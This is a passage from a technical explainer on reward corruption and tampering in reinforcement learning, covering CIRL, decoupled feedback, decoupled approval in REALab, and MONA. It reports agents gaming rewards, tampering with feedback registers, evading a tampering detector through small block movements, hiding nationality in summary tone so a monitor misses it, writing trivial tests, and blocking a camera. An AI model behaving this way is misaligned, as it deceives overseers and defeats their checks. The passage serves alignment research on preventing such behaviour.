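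But any corruption that would also have occurred under π^safe remains. Suppose the user enters corrections on a keypad whose keys for rocks and diamonds are swapped. Under π^safe, the agent would have walked to the user, waited, and received a function that rewards rocks. The counterfactual agent predicts this correctly and therefore collects rocks, although the user wanted diamonds. In the gridworld with the two parents, the agent would make the same kind of mistake if the mother gave bad advice.

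The method may also lead the agent to ignore the correction that would solve the problem. Suppose the user sees the robot carrying rocks, discovers the swapped keys and corrects the reward function. Under π^safe, the robot would have stood still and the user would have noticed nothing, so the counterfactual reward function does not include the correction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this general drawback and a similar one for direct learning, where an agent with a wrong likelihood may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

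A designer who finds such a fault will want to change the learning process. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process humans can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so the designer has to settle a lot in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if its current learning process would never change. It then has no motive to prevent users from changing the process, for the same reason that a TI-ignoring agent does not protect its reward function. If the learning goes wrong, users can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function.

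### A robot that misreads a human

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced CIRL, the best-known form of direct learning. CIRL is a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that only the human knows. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn about θ and the human has a reason to teach the robot.

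In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If the robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely and sees the human make two paperclips, it can infer that θ is probably above ½. Its best estimate is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. But suppose θ is really 0.1 and the human made two staples, which the robot mistook for paperclips. The robot's 90 paperclips are worth 9 to the human, while 90 staples would have been worth 81.

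This cannot happen in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, because both players observe the state and each other's actions accurately. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption in their 2017 paper on corrupt rewards. They construct a case with two states, s₁ and s₂, in which the robot may consistently misperceive the human's action in s₂.

The robot can go to either state with certainty, or it can choose a third action, w, which lets the human's action affect what happens next. Whenever it chooses w in s₂, it sees the human take the action that favours s₂. Afterwards, they stay in s₂ half the time and move to s₁ half the time. Two hypotheses explain this equally well:

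| | The human wants | What the human really does in s₂ | Result of that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: the robot misperceives actions in s₂ | s₁ | Tries to move to s₁ | Succeeds half the time |
| H2: the robot perceives actions correctly | s₂ | Tries to stay in s₂ | Succeeds half the time |

Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so further observation cannot help the robot choose between them. If it starts out giving H2 a probability of 90%, it will still do so after a million steps. The sensible choice is then to go to s₂ and stay there. If H1 is true, the robot spends all its time in the wrong state and suffers the maximum regret. This resembles the earlier result that an agent that maximizes expected intended reward can still have regret close to 1.

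### Who is right about CIRL

Everitt and colleagues built this example in response to a disagreement among AI safety researchers. Some argued that CIRL agents are not vulnerable to corruption, because they use what they observe only as evidence about the true reward and have no incentive to corrupt it. Others replied that the agents never observe the reward itself, only behaviour that depends on it, so they are as vulnerable as ordinary reinforcement learners.

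The first group is right about incentives, at least under the assumptions of Claim 4. The robot in the example did not cause the fault in s₂ and does not value the false evidence. If it could give up some reward to have its camera tested, it might well do so. With a 10% chance of being in the wrong state, and a reward of 1 per step in the right state and 0 in the wrong one, a perfect test would be worth up to 0.1 per remaining step.

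But the second group is right that a robot with no interest in corrupting evidence can still be misled by evidence that is already corrupt. The 2017 paper concludes that highly intelligent CIRL agents may be prone to "wireheading", because they may find states where all the evidence indicates a very high reward. The robot stays in s₂ because it wrongly believes that the human wants it there, so the term "wireheading" is misleading here if it suggests a motive to seize the reward.

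The claim that CIRL agents are as vulnerable as ordinary reinforcement learners is too strong. A state can fool an ordinary reinforcement learner just by displaying a high reward, whereas the CIRL example requires a consistent misperception, a matching uncertainty about the effects of the human's actions, and a human who cannot reveal their preference anywhere else. Everitt and colleagues concede in a footnote that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable for this reason.

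The argument about incentives also covers only the evidence that reaches the robot. When the human cannot see the whole state either, the robot's actions may affect what the human knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) extends the model to this setting. It defines an assistant's action as interfering if another available action would have given the human a more informative observation. Claim 4 does not address such actions, because it concerns the robot's goals for the data it receives from the user.

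In the two-state example, the human cannot influence what happens in s₁, so the robot learns about the human's preference only from s₂, where its perception may be false. Observations of the human's preference from other, uncorrupted states would let the robot check what it learned in s₂.

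## Learning the true reward from feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has the same problem in every state that the robot had in s₂, because it can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a robot's sensor falsely shows a reward of 1 in the shower, no observation from another state contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues (2017) call such states self-observing. Their remedy is to give the agent feedback about a state while it is in a different one.

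### Decoupled feedback

In the decoupled version of the corrupt-reward model, each state s has its own observed reward function R̂_s. An agent in s receives a pair

⟨s′, R̂_s(s′)⟩,

where s′ is a randomly chosen state and R̂_s(s′) is the reward attributed to it by the feedback available in s. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen about standing in the shower and get the answer 0. The second entry is blank if the agent cannot find out about s′ from s. The feedback is corrupt if R̂_s(s′) differs from the intended reward R*(s′). As before, asking again in the same place produces the same answer.

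An observation graph has an arrow from state s to state s′ if an agent in s can observe the reward of s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's only arrow points back to itself. Decoupled feedback adds arrows between states, so the agent can observe the shower's reward from the kitchen and the hall as well as from the shower.

In the earlier example with states A and B, the agent observed a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B and knew that at most one state was corrupt. Suppose it now receives feedback about both states in both places:

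| | Feedback in A about (A, B) | Feedback in B about (A, B) | Possible intended rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any true rewards other than (0, 1) would mean that both states were corrupt. Feedback from two states is enough here only because it matches. If the feedback in B were (1, 1) instead, the agent could be sure that B is worth 1 but could not tell what A is worth.

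### The majority-vote theorem

Theorem 19 of the paper gives a general condition for learning the intended reward. It adapts the assumption of limited reward corruption, so that all feedback in safe states is accurate and at most q risky states give any false feedback. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. It can then learn the intended reward of every state in finite expected time if, for each state s′, it can observe the reward of s′ from

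- at least one safe state, or
- more than 2q states.

The agent can trust feedback from a safe state. If s′ instead has more than 2q observers, at most q of their reports are false, so more than q are true. The true reports all give the same value, R*(s′), so they form a majority. With exactly 2q observers, q identical false reports could produce a tie.

This argument holds even if the observers' errors are correlated and the false reports all agree, as long as at most q reports are false. The agent can manage with fewer observers if it identifies and ignores the corrupt states. Suppose q = 1 and two states contradict a third about the shower. The third state must be the corrupt one, so the agent can trust everything it learns in the other two, including about states it can observe from only one of them.

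Decoupling lets an agent learn the intended rewards despite many more corrupt states. In a world with 1,000 risky states, two corrupt states were enough to give the Bayesian agents of Theorem 16 a regret of 0.999. If the agent can observe every state from every other, it can learn all the intended rewards even with 499 corrupt states. If it can observe all the other states from one safe state, it can learn all the intended rewards even if every other state is corrupt.

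Some limit on corruption is still necessary, because the no-free-lunch argument applies again if all states may give the same inverted feedback.

Once the agent knows the intended reward, it faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Under the same conditions, the Bayesian agent that maximizes expected intended reward has zero long-run regret per step (Theorem 20). The proof compares it with an agent that explores until it knows the intended reward and then follows UCRL2, a standard learning algorithm. The exploration adds only finite regret, and the regret of UCRL2 over t steps grows only slightly faster than √t, so this agent's regret per step shrinks to zero. The Bayesian agent minimizes expected regret over its prior. If it kept incurring a fixed amount of regret per step in some world with positive prior probability, its expected regret would eventually exceed that of the other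 agent, which is a contradiction.

### Which learning methods meet the condition

Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to four ways of learning what people want: ordinary reinforcement learning, CIRL, learning values from stories such as novels and news reports, and a form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning in which a human occasionally evaluates a situation carefully.

| Method | Where the agent can learn about a state's reward | Does it meet the condition? |
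|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Only in that state | Only if there is no corruption |
| CIRL | In states from which it can soon reach that state | In some environments |
| Stories | Wherever it can hear a story about that state | Yes, by majority vote |
| Careful human evaluation | In a safe state, such as the laboratory | Yes, by trusting the safe state |

The theorem's guarantee covers ordinary reinforcement learning only if q is 0, because each risky state has one observer, itself, and the theorem requires more than 2q. In CIRL, the human's choice of one action over another shows that the states it leads to are at least as good as the alternatives. This gives information about other states, but mostly nearby ones, so a state may have too few observers for the accurate ones to outnumber the corrupt ones.

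The favourable conclusions about stories and human evaluation are less certain, because they rest on informal judgements about what is realistic. For example, an agent might find a state in which it hears only stories about its own greatness, and the majority vote works only if such states are rare. Everitt and colleagues think that an agent with several sources of evidence is probably safest. They point out that people learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

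The theorem also shows only that the data are sufficient, and a particular learner may not use them well. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested this with language models. In its game, one of two options earns a point, and a source reports the result of each round. After round 4, the options may swap values, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both. The reports alone cannot distinguish a swap from a lying source, so the prompt includes one verified record, which gives the real result of a later round next to the source's report. Like feedback from a safe state, this record settles whether the source is lying, because a source that starts lying lies in every later round.

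Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct identified every lying source, but when the source was honest and nothing had changed, it called the source a liar 38% of the time. It was always right when the prompt stated the answer, so it could read the prompt. Its accuracy on these honest cases was 35 percentage points lower when the record covered round 6 instead of round 5, although both records are equally informative. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrongly accused an honest source 26% of the time in the same situation, but the rules that Nik Khah registered in advance discount this figure. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason in writing first, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that can reason before answering.

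### A faulty observer and a misleading object

The majority vote relies on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that corruption depends on the state the agent is in, "not the state being observed". This is reasonable for a broken sensor. A short circuit in the shower may falsify everything the robot learns there, but it does not affect what the robot hears in the kitchen.

Suppose instead that the robot has to judge a stone in a display case. A diamond is worth 1 and glass is worth 0, and the stone is glass. The kitchen, the hall and the study can each give the robot feedback about the stone, and the designer assumes that at most one of the three is corrupt, so q = 1. There are three observers, which is more than 2q = 2, so the theorem appears to apply.

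| What is wrong | Kitchen | Hall | Study | Majority | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera in the study is faulty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The glass looks like a diamond from everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, the answers from the kitchen and the hall form a majority against the answer from the study. In the second, all three observers confirm the false answer even though every camera works properly.

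The second case does not contradict the theorem. A state counts as corrupt if it gives false feedback about anything, so all three places are corrupt and the designer's assumption that q = 1 is false. Adding observers doesn't help if all n observers give false feedback about the stone, because q is then at least n and the condition n > 2q cannot hold. Safe states don't help either, because feedback in a safe state is by definition accurate about every state the agent can ask about there. A laboratory in which the glass passes for a diamond is therefore not safe, however well its equipment works.

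A grid can show the difference, with a row for each state the agent can be in and a column for each state it can ask about. A faulty observer puts errors in one row, while a misleading object puts them in one column. The agent takes a vote among the entries in each column, so it can correct for a few bad rows but not for a column that is wrong throughout.

If all errors are of the second kind, decoupling brings no benefit. The agent gets the same answer about s′ wherever it asks, so it effectively has a single observed reward function, as in the original corrupt-reward model, and that model's negative results apply again. Everitt and colleagues recognize that human misjudgements probably call for different assumptions from sensor faults. They note that quantilisation remains available in such cases because its guarantee does not depend on the source of the corruption.

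A similar result exists for juries. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that jurors err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, note that jurors usually learn about the crime only through shared evidence, and prove that the probability of a correct majority then approaches the probability that this evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in one case out of ten, even a very large jury will be wrong about that often.

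Language models used as judges also tend to fail on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a unanimous verdict from ten judges carried about as much evidence as one from 3.5 independent judges. Several graders run on one submission may likewise share errors.

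To detect the glass, the robot needs a test that glass fails, such as a scratch test. In the theorem's terms, this test adds an accurate entry to the bad column. But the robot must also know to trust that entry over all the others, and the vote cannot establish this.

### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

Theorem 19 treats corruption as a fixed property of each state. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent can change it, for instance by building a delusion box around itself. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, the pictures on the lens move with the agent, so one act of tampering can corrupt what the agent sees in many places.

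*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), an early version of the 2021 tampering paper, discusses this case for an agent whose reward comes from a predictor trained on human feedback. Decoupled feedback lets the predictor learn that covering the cameras is bad before the agent has done it. The predictor can also withhold reward from a situation that looks good until feedback from a trusted situation confirms it. With a plain reward signal, an agent that corrupts the signal by accident receives more reward and learns to do it again.

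These advantages may not be enough if the agent takes the predictor's future training into account. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of reward per step for 100 steps by feeding the predictor false data, and the retrained predictor then gives it 1 unit more per step than it would have received by behaving honestly. Over 1,000 steps, the agent gains 900 − 100 = 800 units. Training the predictor more slowly makes such a plan less attractive, but it also delays legitimate corrections. Everitt and Hutter conclude that decoupled feedback may not be enough on its own. They suggest combining it with other designs, such as reward functions that ignore future feedback or use the feedback the agent would have received under a default policy.

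Decoupled feedback also cannot replace current-reward-function optimization, because an agent that overwrites its reward also cancels any penalty the predictor would have given.

### The cost of visiting every state

To collect the votes, the agent in the proof of Theorem 19 walks at random until it has received feedback about every state from every state where such feedback is available. Let D be the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart, using the best route. With |S| states and |A| actions, the expected learning time is at most

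4D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³.

The best route to a given state takes at most 2D steps with probability at least 1/2, and a random walk follows that route for 2D steps with probability 1/|A|^(2D). The agent therefore needs at most 4D · |A|^(2D) steps on average to reach the state. Of the three factors of |S|, one arises because each visit gives feedback about only one randomly chosen state, and the other two come from the number of pairs of observing and observed states.

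For a small world with 10 states, 4 actions and D = 5, the bound is about 21 billion steps. An agent that already knew how to get from state to state would need only a few thousand. But both agents have to visit the corrupt states as well as the uncorrupted ones, because they don't know in advance which are which.

The theorem also requires that the agent can always return from any state it enters. A robot that falls down the stairs and breaks can't collect more feedback, so a world with such traps does not meet this requirement. Where traps exist, a safe state is more useful than a majority vote, because the robot can ask in the laboratory whether falling down the stairs is bad. It still has to learn which actions lead to the stairs, and the algorithm in the proof of Theorem 20 learns this by trying them. The long-run regret in that theorem does not reflect the losses from this exploration,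 because any finite loss becomes negligible when averaged over unlimited time.

If an environment is too large for the agent to visit every state, the agent would have to generalize from the states it has visited to similar ones. Everitt and colleagues leave open when this would work. An agent that misidentifies its state may also count one corrupt observer several times, which can turn a minority of false reports into a majority.

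*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to actions instead of states, so the agent can receive feedback about an action it is not taking.

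## Scoring an action sampled separately from the action taken

In decoupled approval, a method from Uesato and colleagues, the agent independently samples two actions from its policy at each step. It takes the first, asks a supervisor to score the second, and learns only from that score.

An ordinary agent gets a score for the action it has just taken, so an action that inflates the score gets credit for the inflation. Under decoupled approval, the agent asks for a score on a separately sampled action, and that action gets the inflated score.

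### Corrupt-feedback decision processes

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe the underlying model, the corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. In state Sₜ the agent takes an action Aₜ and submits a query Kₜ. The supervisor's true answer is

Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ),

but the agent receives

D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁),

where c is the corruption function. The next state, Sₜ₊₁, depends on the action but not on the query. An action can therefore corrupt the answer through the state it leads to. The state includes any lasting damage to the feedback process, so the model covers an agent that tampers once and benefits for a long time.

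In decoupled approval, the queries are actions, and δ(s, k) measures how much the supervisor approves of action k in state s. Unlike an ordinary reward, approval already accounts for the action's long-term consequences. The agent can therefore optimize *myopically*, choosing the action with the highest expected approval at each step and giving no weight to later approval.

Because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which Uesato and colleagues cite, this method also needs an assumption about the corruption. They assume that it is additive and query-independent:

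c(s, k, d) = d + c_s.

Each state s has a fixed offset c_s, which shifts the answer by the same amount whatever the agent asks. For example, the agent's action can press a button that adds 10 points to the next score, but the extra points don't depend on the question.

### One point against ten

Suppose an agent can work honestly or tamper. The supervisor's approval is 1 for honest work and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the observed score. An ordinary agent observes 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper.

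Now suppose the agent samples its query separately from its action, and tampers with probability p. The answer includes the bonus of 10 with probability p, whatever the agent asks about. The average observed approval is therefore 1 + 10p for honest work and 10p for tampering, so honest work still leads by 1 at every value of p.

### Why the corruption cancels

The first of the paper's two algorithms is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π to make well-scored actions more likely. At each step it does the following:

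1. It draws an action a and a query k independently from π(· | s).
2. It carries out a, which leads to the next state s′.
3. It receives the observed approval d̃ = δ(s, k) + c_s′.
4. It changes θ by α · d̃ · ∇log π(k | s), where α is the learning rate.

The gradient ∇log π(k | s) is the direction in which θ has to move to make k more likely. Proposition 7 states that the expected update is the same as it would be without corruption. To prove this, split the expected update (leaving out α) into two terms:

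E[d̃ ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′ ∇log π(k | s)].

The first term is the update from true approval. In the second, c_s′ depends on the action a, while the gradient depends on the query k. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

E[c_s′ ∇log π(k | s)] = E[c_s′] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The last factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all queries add up to 1 and their total cannot change:

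Σₖ π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s) = Σₖ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

When the scored action k is sampled separately from the action taken, a, the corruption term vanishes, however large the offsets are. In ordinary learning, k and a are the same action, so the expectation does not factor and the corruption term is ∇E[c_s′]. This is the direction in which expected corruption rises fastest, so the agent learns to increase it.

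In the example, let θ be the log-odds of tampering, so that a positive change makes tampering more likely. If the agent currently tampers half the time and α is 1, four combinations are equally likely:

| Action taken | Action asked about | Observed approval | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 | −0.5 |
| Honest | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Honest | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |

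The average change is −0.25, the same as it would be without the bonus. For an ordinary agent, only the cases in the first and last rows can occur, and the average change is +2.25.

The guarantee covers the average update, so single updates may go the wrong way. Here they range from −5.5 to +5, with an average of −0.25. Large offsets therefore make learning noisier. A correct expected update also does not ensure that the policy will eventually be the best one, because a policy-gradient method can get stuck. Uesato and colleagues show convergence to the best policy only when expected approval is a concave function of the policy's parameters.

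Proofs based on causal diagrams start from the agent's objective, whereas Proposition 7 starts from the learning algorithm and shows which behaviour it reinforces.

### Q-learning and a hidden correlation

The second algorithm adapts Q-learning. It stores an estimate Q(s, k) of the approval for each state and action, and after each query it moves that estimate towards the observed answer. Proposition 10 states that for any two actions k and k′, the difference

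Q(s, k) − Q(s, k′)

converges to the true difference in approval, δ(s, k) − δ(s, k′), with probability 1. The estimates themselves may be too high, because the offsets raise all of them, but the actions end up in the right order. If the supervisor's approval is accurate, the agent therefore learns the intended behaviour, which makes this a performance guarantee as well as an incentive guarantee.

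Independent sampling alone is not enough here, because the policy changes during training. The action and the query are independent given the current policy, but when the policy favours tampering, the agent is more likely both to tamper and to query about tampering. Over training, queries about tampering therefore coincide with the bonus more often than queries about honest work do.

Suppose that the agent tampers 90% of the time in one half of its training and 10% in the other, and asks about tampering equally often. The average answers are then:

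| | Asked about honest work | Asked about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| While tampering 90% of the time | 10 | 9 |
| While tampering 10% of the time | 2 | 1 |
| Average over all questions | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Average with both halves weighted equally | 6 | 5 |

Honest work scores 1 higher than tampering in each half, but tampering scores 5.4 higher when all the questions are pooled, because the agent asks 90% of its questions about tampering while the bonus is common. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

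An importance-sampling correction solves the problem by dividing the learning rate by the probability of the query. If the agent asks about tampering nine times as often as about honest work, each answer about honest work moves its estimate nine times as far as an answer about tampering. This has the same effect as weighting the two halves equally, so it restores the lead of 1.

The paper tests this on the same example, running each algorithm 100 times with random initial estimates. With the correction, the estimates favoured honest work more than 80% of the time in 98 of the 100 runs. They did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling. The policy-gradient version did so in 95 runs.

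### When the bonus depends on the question

The guarantee assumes that the bonus is the same for every question. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the observed feedback specifically for questions about those actions themselves.

Suppose that tampering still adds 10, but only to answers about tampering. The average answer about honest work is then 1, and the average answer about tampering is 10p:

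| Tampering rate p | Same bonus for both questions: honest / tamper | Bonus only for tampering questions: honest / tamper |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0.5 |
| 10% | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 50% | 6 / 5 | 1 / 5 |
| 90% | 10 / 9 | 1 / 9 |

Learning makes tampering more common when its rate, p, is above 0.1, and rarer when p is below 0.1. The outcome depends on the initial value of p, and a run of unlucky updates could move p across the threshold. The paper suggests that a weaker guarantee may be possible if self-aggrandizing actions stay rare enough throughout training, but does not prove one.

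The bonus doesn't have to be exactly equal for every question. If tampering adds b_T to answers about tampering and b_H to answers about honest work, honest work leads by

1 − p(b_T − b_H).

The size of the corruption matters less than how much it favours the action that caused it. With bonuses of 10 and 9.5, the lead is at least 0.5 even if the agent always tampers.

Some corruption that isn't additive is also harmless on average. Suppose tampering jams the display at 10, whatever the supervisor answers. Honest work then leads by 1 − p. Learning slows as tampering becomes more common, but still goes in the right direction unless the agent always tampers, in which case the displayed answers contain no information. If tampering instead swaps the two answers, so that 1 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1, the lead is 1 − 2p, and tampering scores higher once p exceeds one half.

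### False information for the supervisor

An agent may also mislead the supervisor about the state of the world. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, suppose the supervisor watches the goal area through a camera and the agent covers the lens with four pictures of diamonds. The supervisor now thinks the task is done, and so approves when asked about standing still and objects when asked about fetching the real diamond. The false image changes the two answers by different amounts, so the corruption is not query-independent and Proposition 7 does not apply.

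The low tampering rate that protected the agent in the last example may not help here, because the pictures stay on the lens and bias every later answer, even if the agent never tampers again. A lasting offset would still cancel out if it were the same for all questions.

The same distinction applies to people. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an automated personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games because that makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. If the assistant only put the user in a generous mood that raised every rating equally, decoupled approval would cancel the effect. But dependence on games raises the ratings for suggesting games in particular.

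False observations weaken the proof less when the *agent* receives them. If the agent sees only an image o, it draws both the action and the query from π(· | o). The action and the query are still independent given o, so the corruption term is still zero. The agent may still choose badly, because it cannot distinguish states that produce the same image and can learn only their average approval.

The model also assumes that asking a question does not affect the world. If an assistant's questions persuade the user, the questions themselves could corrupt the answers, and sampling the action separately would not prevent this.

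### The REALab experiment

In 2020, the two papers tested these ideas in REALab, a simulated 3D environment in which the agent can tamper with all its feedback. REALab stores this feedback in registers, which are physical objects in the agent's world. A typical register consists of two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis represents the stored number. Most simulators instead deliver the reward through a channel that the agent cannot affect.

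The agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving the second block corrupts only the next reading, because the simulator puts that block in a new position at each step. Moving the first block, the base, corrupts every later reading by the same amount, because the simulator places the second block relative to the base's *original* position. This closely resembles the additive corruption in the proofs, although Uesato and colleagues say REALab does not fully satisfy their assumption.

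In the main task, an agent collects apples in a room. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple, worth 10, is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

The supervisor was a neural network taken from an agent that had learned the task from secure rewards. It scored each action by that agent's estimate of the action's long-term value, minus the average estimate over all actions. It did not penalize tampering itself. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

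| Learning method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning, not decoupled | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradients, not decoupled | 18% | 13.4 |
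| Decoupled policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Agents trained with decoupled policy gradients tampered no more often than the agent trained on secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from tampering. The remaining 6% is therefore consistent with accidents, such as bumping into a block on the way to an apple.

Most of the reduction in tampering came from replacing rewards with myopically optimized approval. With policy gradients, this lowered tampering from 78% to 18%, and decoupling lowered it further to 6%. Agents without decoupling tampered when their route led past a register, but did not detour to find one.

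The results average two training runs with different random seeds, each evaluated after training. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between seeds, so the difference between 18% and 6% is probably not due to chance. For standard reinforcement learning, the rates varied by 20 points across three seeds. Returns varied by up to 1 between seeds, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 means little.

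A second task, in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, provides weaker evidence about the effect of decoupling. Agents trained with standard learning tampered in 68% of episodes, while those trained with any of the approval methods, decoupled or not, tampered in 3% or fewer. The supervisor for this task had learned to disapprove of tampering, which may have been enough to prevent most of it without decoupling.

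#### The detector that the agent learned to evade

The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering and normal behaviour. It penalized the agent in proportion to the estimated probability of tampering and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 50%. When tested on a standard agent it had not seen in training, the detector caught every episode with tampering.

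An agent trained against the detector eventually learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time, instead of moving one all the way. It tampered without triggering the cut-off in 46% of episodes. The detector had a perfect record on one agent, but not on an agent that benefited from evading it.

The same detector reduced tampering from 6% to 2% when combined with secure rewards, because the agent had no incentive to find behaviour that the detector missed. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining detection with a learning method that doesn't reward undetected tampering.

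#### Imitation

In another experiment, the agent learned from demonstrations, where the feedback is an expert's action encoded as a whole number. This worked well with secure feedback, giving an average return of 14.0. When the numbers went through the registers, the return fell to about half that for one imitation method and a quarter for the other. Random movements often shifted the register by a constant. That is harmless when the learner only compares scores, but here each number stands for an action, so a shifted number stands for a different one.

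### The supervisor's task

Both guarantees assume that the supervisor's true approval is accurate. In the experiment, a network that had learned from the true reward provided this approval, but designers do not have the true reward when they most need the method. Most agents also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could evaluate.

Decoupling can make the supervisor's task harder. If a robot asks about one action but takes another, the supervisor has to imagine the consequences of the first instead of watching them. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking about larger actions, such as "go to the kitchen", instead of individual motor commands. But a single large action may contain an entire plan for tampering, which makes decoupling more important.

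The propositions also assume simpler agents than those in the experiment. Proposition 10 assumes a separate table entry for each state and action, while a neural network shares parameters between them, so learning about one state can change behaviour in another. This may be why decoupled Q-learning still tampered in 12% of episodes. Proposition 7 does not exactly describe the policy-gradient agent's updates either, because that agent used PPO, which limits the size of each policy change.

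### Myopic optimization without decoupling

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop the myopic half of this approach. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent chooses each action to maximize

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. Unlike in decoupled approval, the agent is scored on the action it takes.

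The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action enables a later one to earn an undeserved reward. By Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards when it chooses an action. The proof uses the path criterion from *Agent Incentives*. The current action affects later states, but no path leads from those states to the immediate reward or the approval that the agent is maximizing. The agent therefore has no reason to prepare a hack that earns reward later, even if the overseer could not have recognized it.

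The theorem leaves the incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by making a human rater think that the action will turn out well. In the example with 1 point against 10, a MONA agent tampers if the bonus arrives at once, just like an ordinary agent. Decoupled approval handles that case, but only under its stronger assumption about the corruption:

| Learning method | Tampering now to raise later scores | Tampering that immediately raises its own score |
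|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Reinforced | Reinforced |
| MONA | Not reinforced | Reinforced |
| Decoupled approval | Not reinforced | Not reinforced if the bonus is the same for every question |

Farquhar and colleagues point out that a MONA agent may still take the first step of a hack by accident, because that step also looks good in the short term, and then exploit the result. They could not prove that myopic optimization rules out any particular class of hacks.

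#### Three experiments

The first two experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning had the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let the reward for the second step influence the first step.

In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary learning, it wrote correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass. It earned a higher measured reward than it did with MONA, but its code did worse on separate high-quality tests. The result held over ten seeds. The prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, in order to leave room for improvement, so the experiment may not represent ordinary programming.

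In the other task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision based on the summary alone. By design, nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer. With ordinary learning, the model encoded nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor, which looked for mentions of nationality, almost never flagged these summaries. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

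The third experiment is closest to input tampering. An agent in a gridworld earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead first blocks the camera with a box so that it can collect the reward twice. A MONA agent has no reason to do this, because blocking the camera earns nothing at that step and the overseer does not approve of it. Agents that optimized their reward over longer horizons were more likely to block the camera.

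#### Approval that depends on outcomes

Theorem 3.1 requires that approval not depend on what actually happens later. If the overseer waits for the outcome before scoring the action, there is again a path from later states to the agent's objective, and the proof fails.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a milder version in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result of that decision determined the summary's approval. The trained model could not coordinate with its future self, but it learned to influence the frozen copy through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions. The overseer therefore has to judge in advance whether a plan looks good, which limits the agent to strategies the overseer can understand. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking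 people could still detect and correct by other means.

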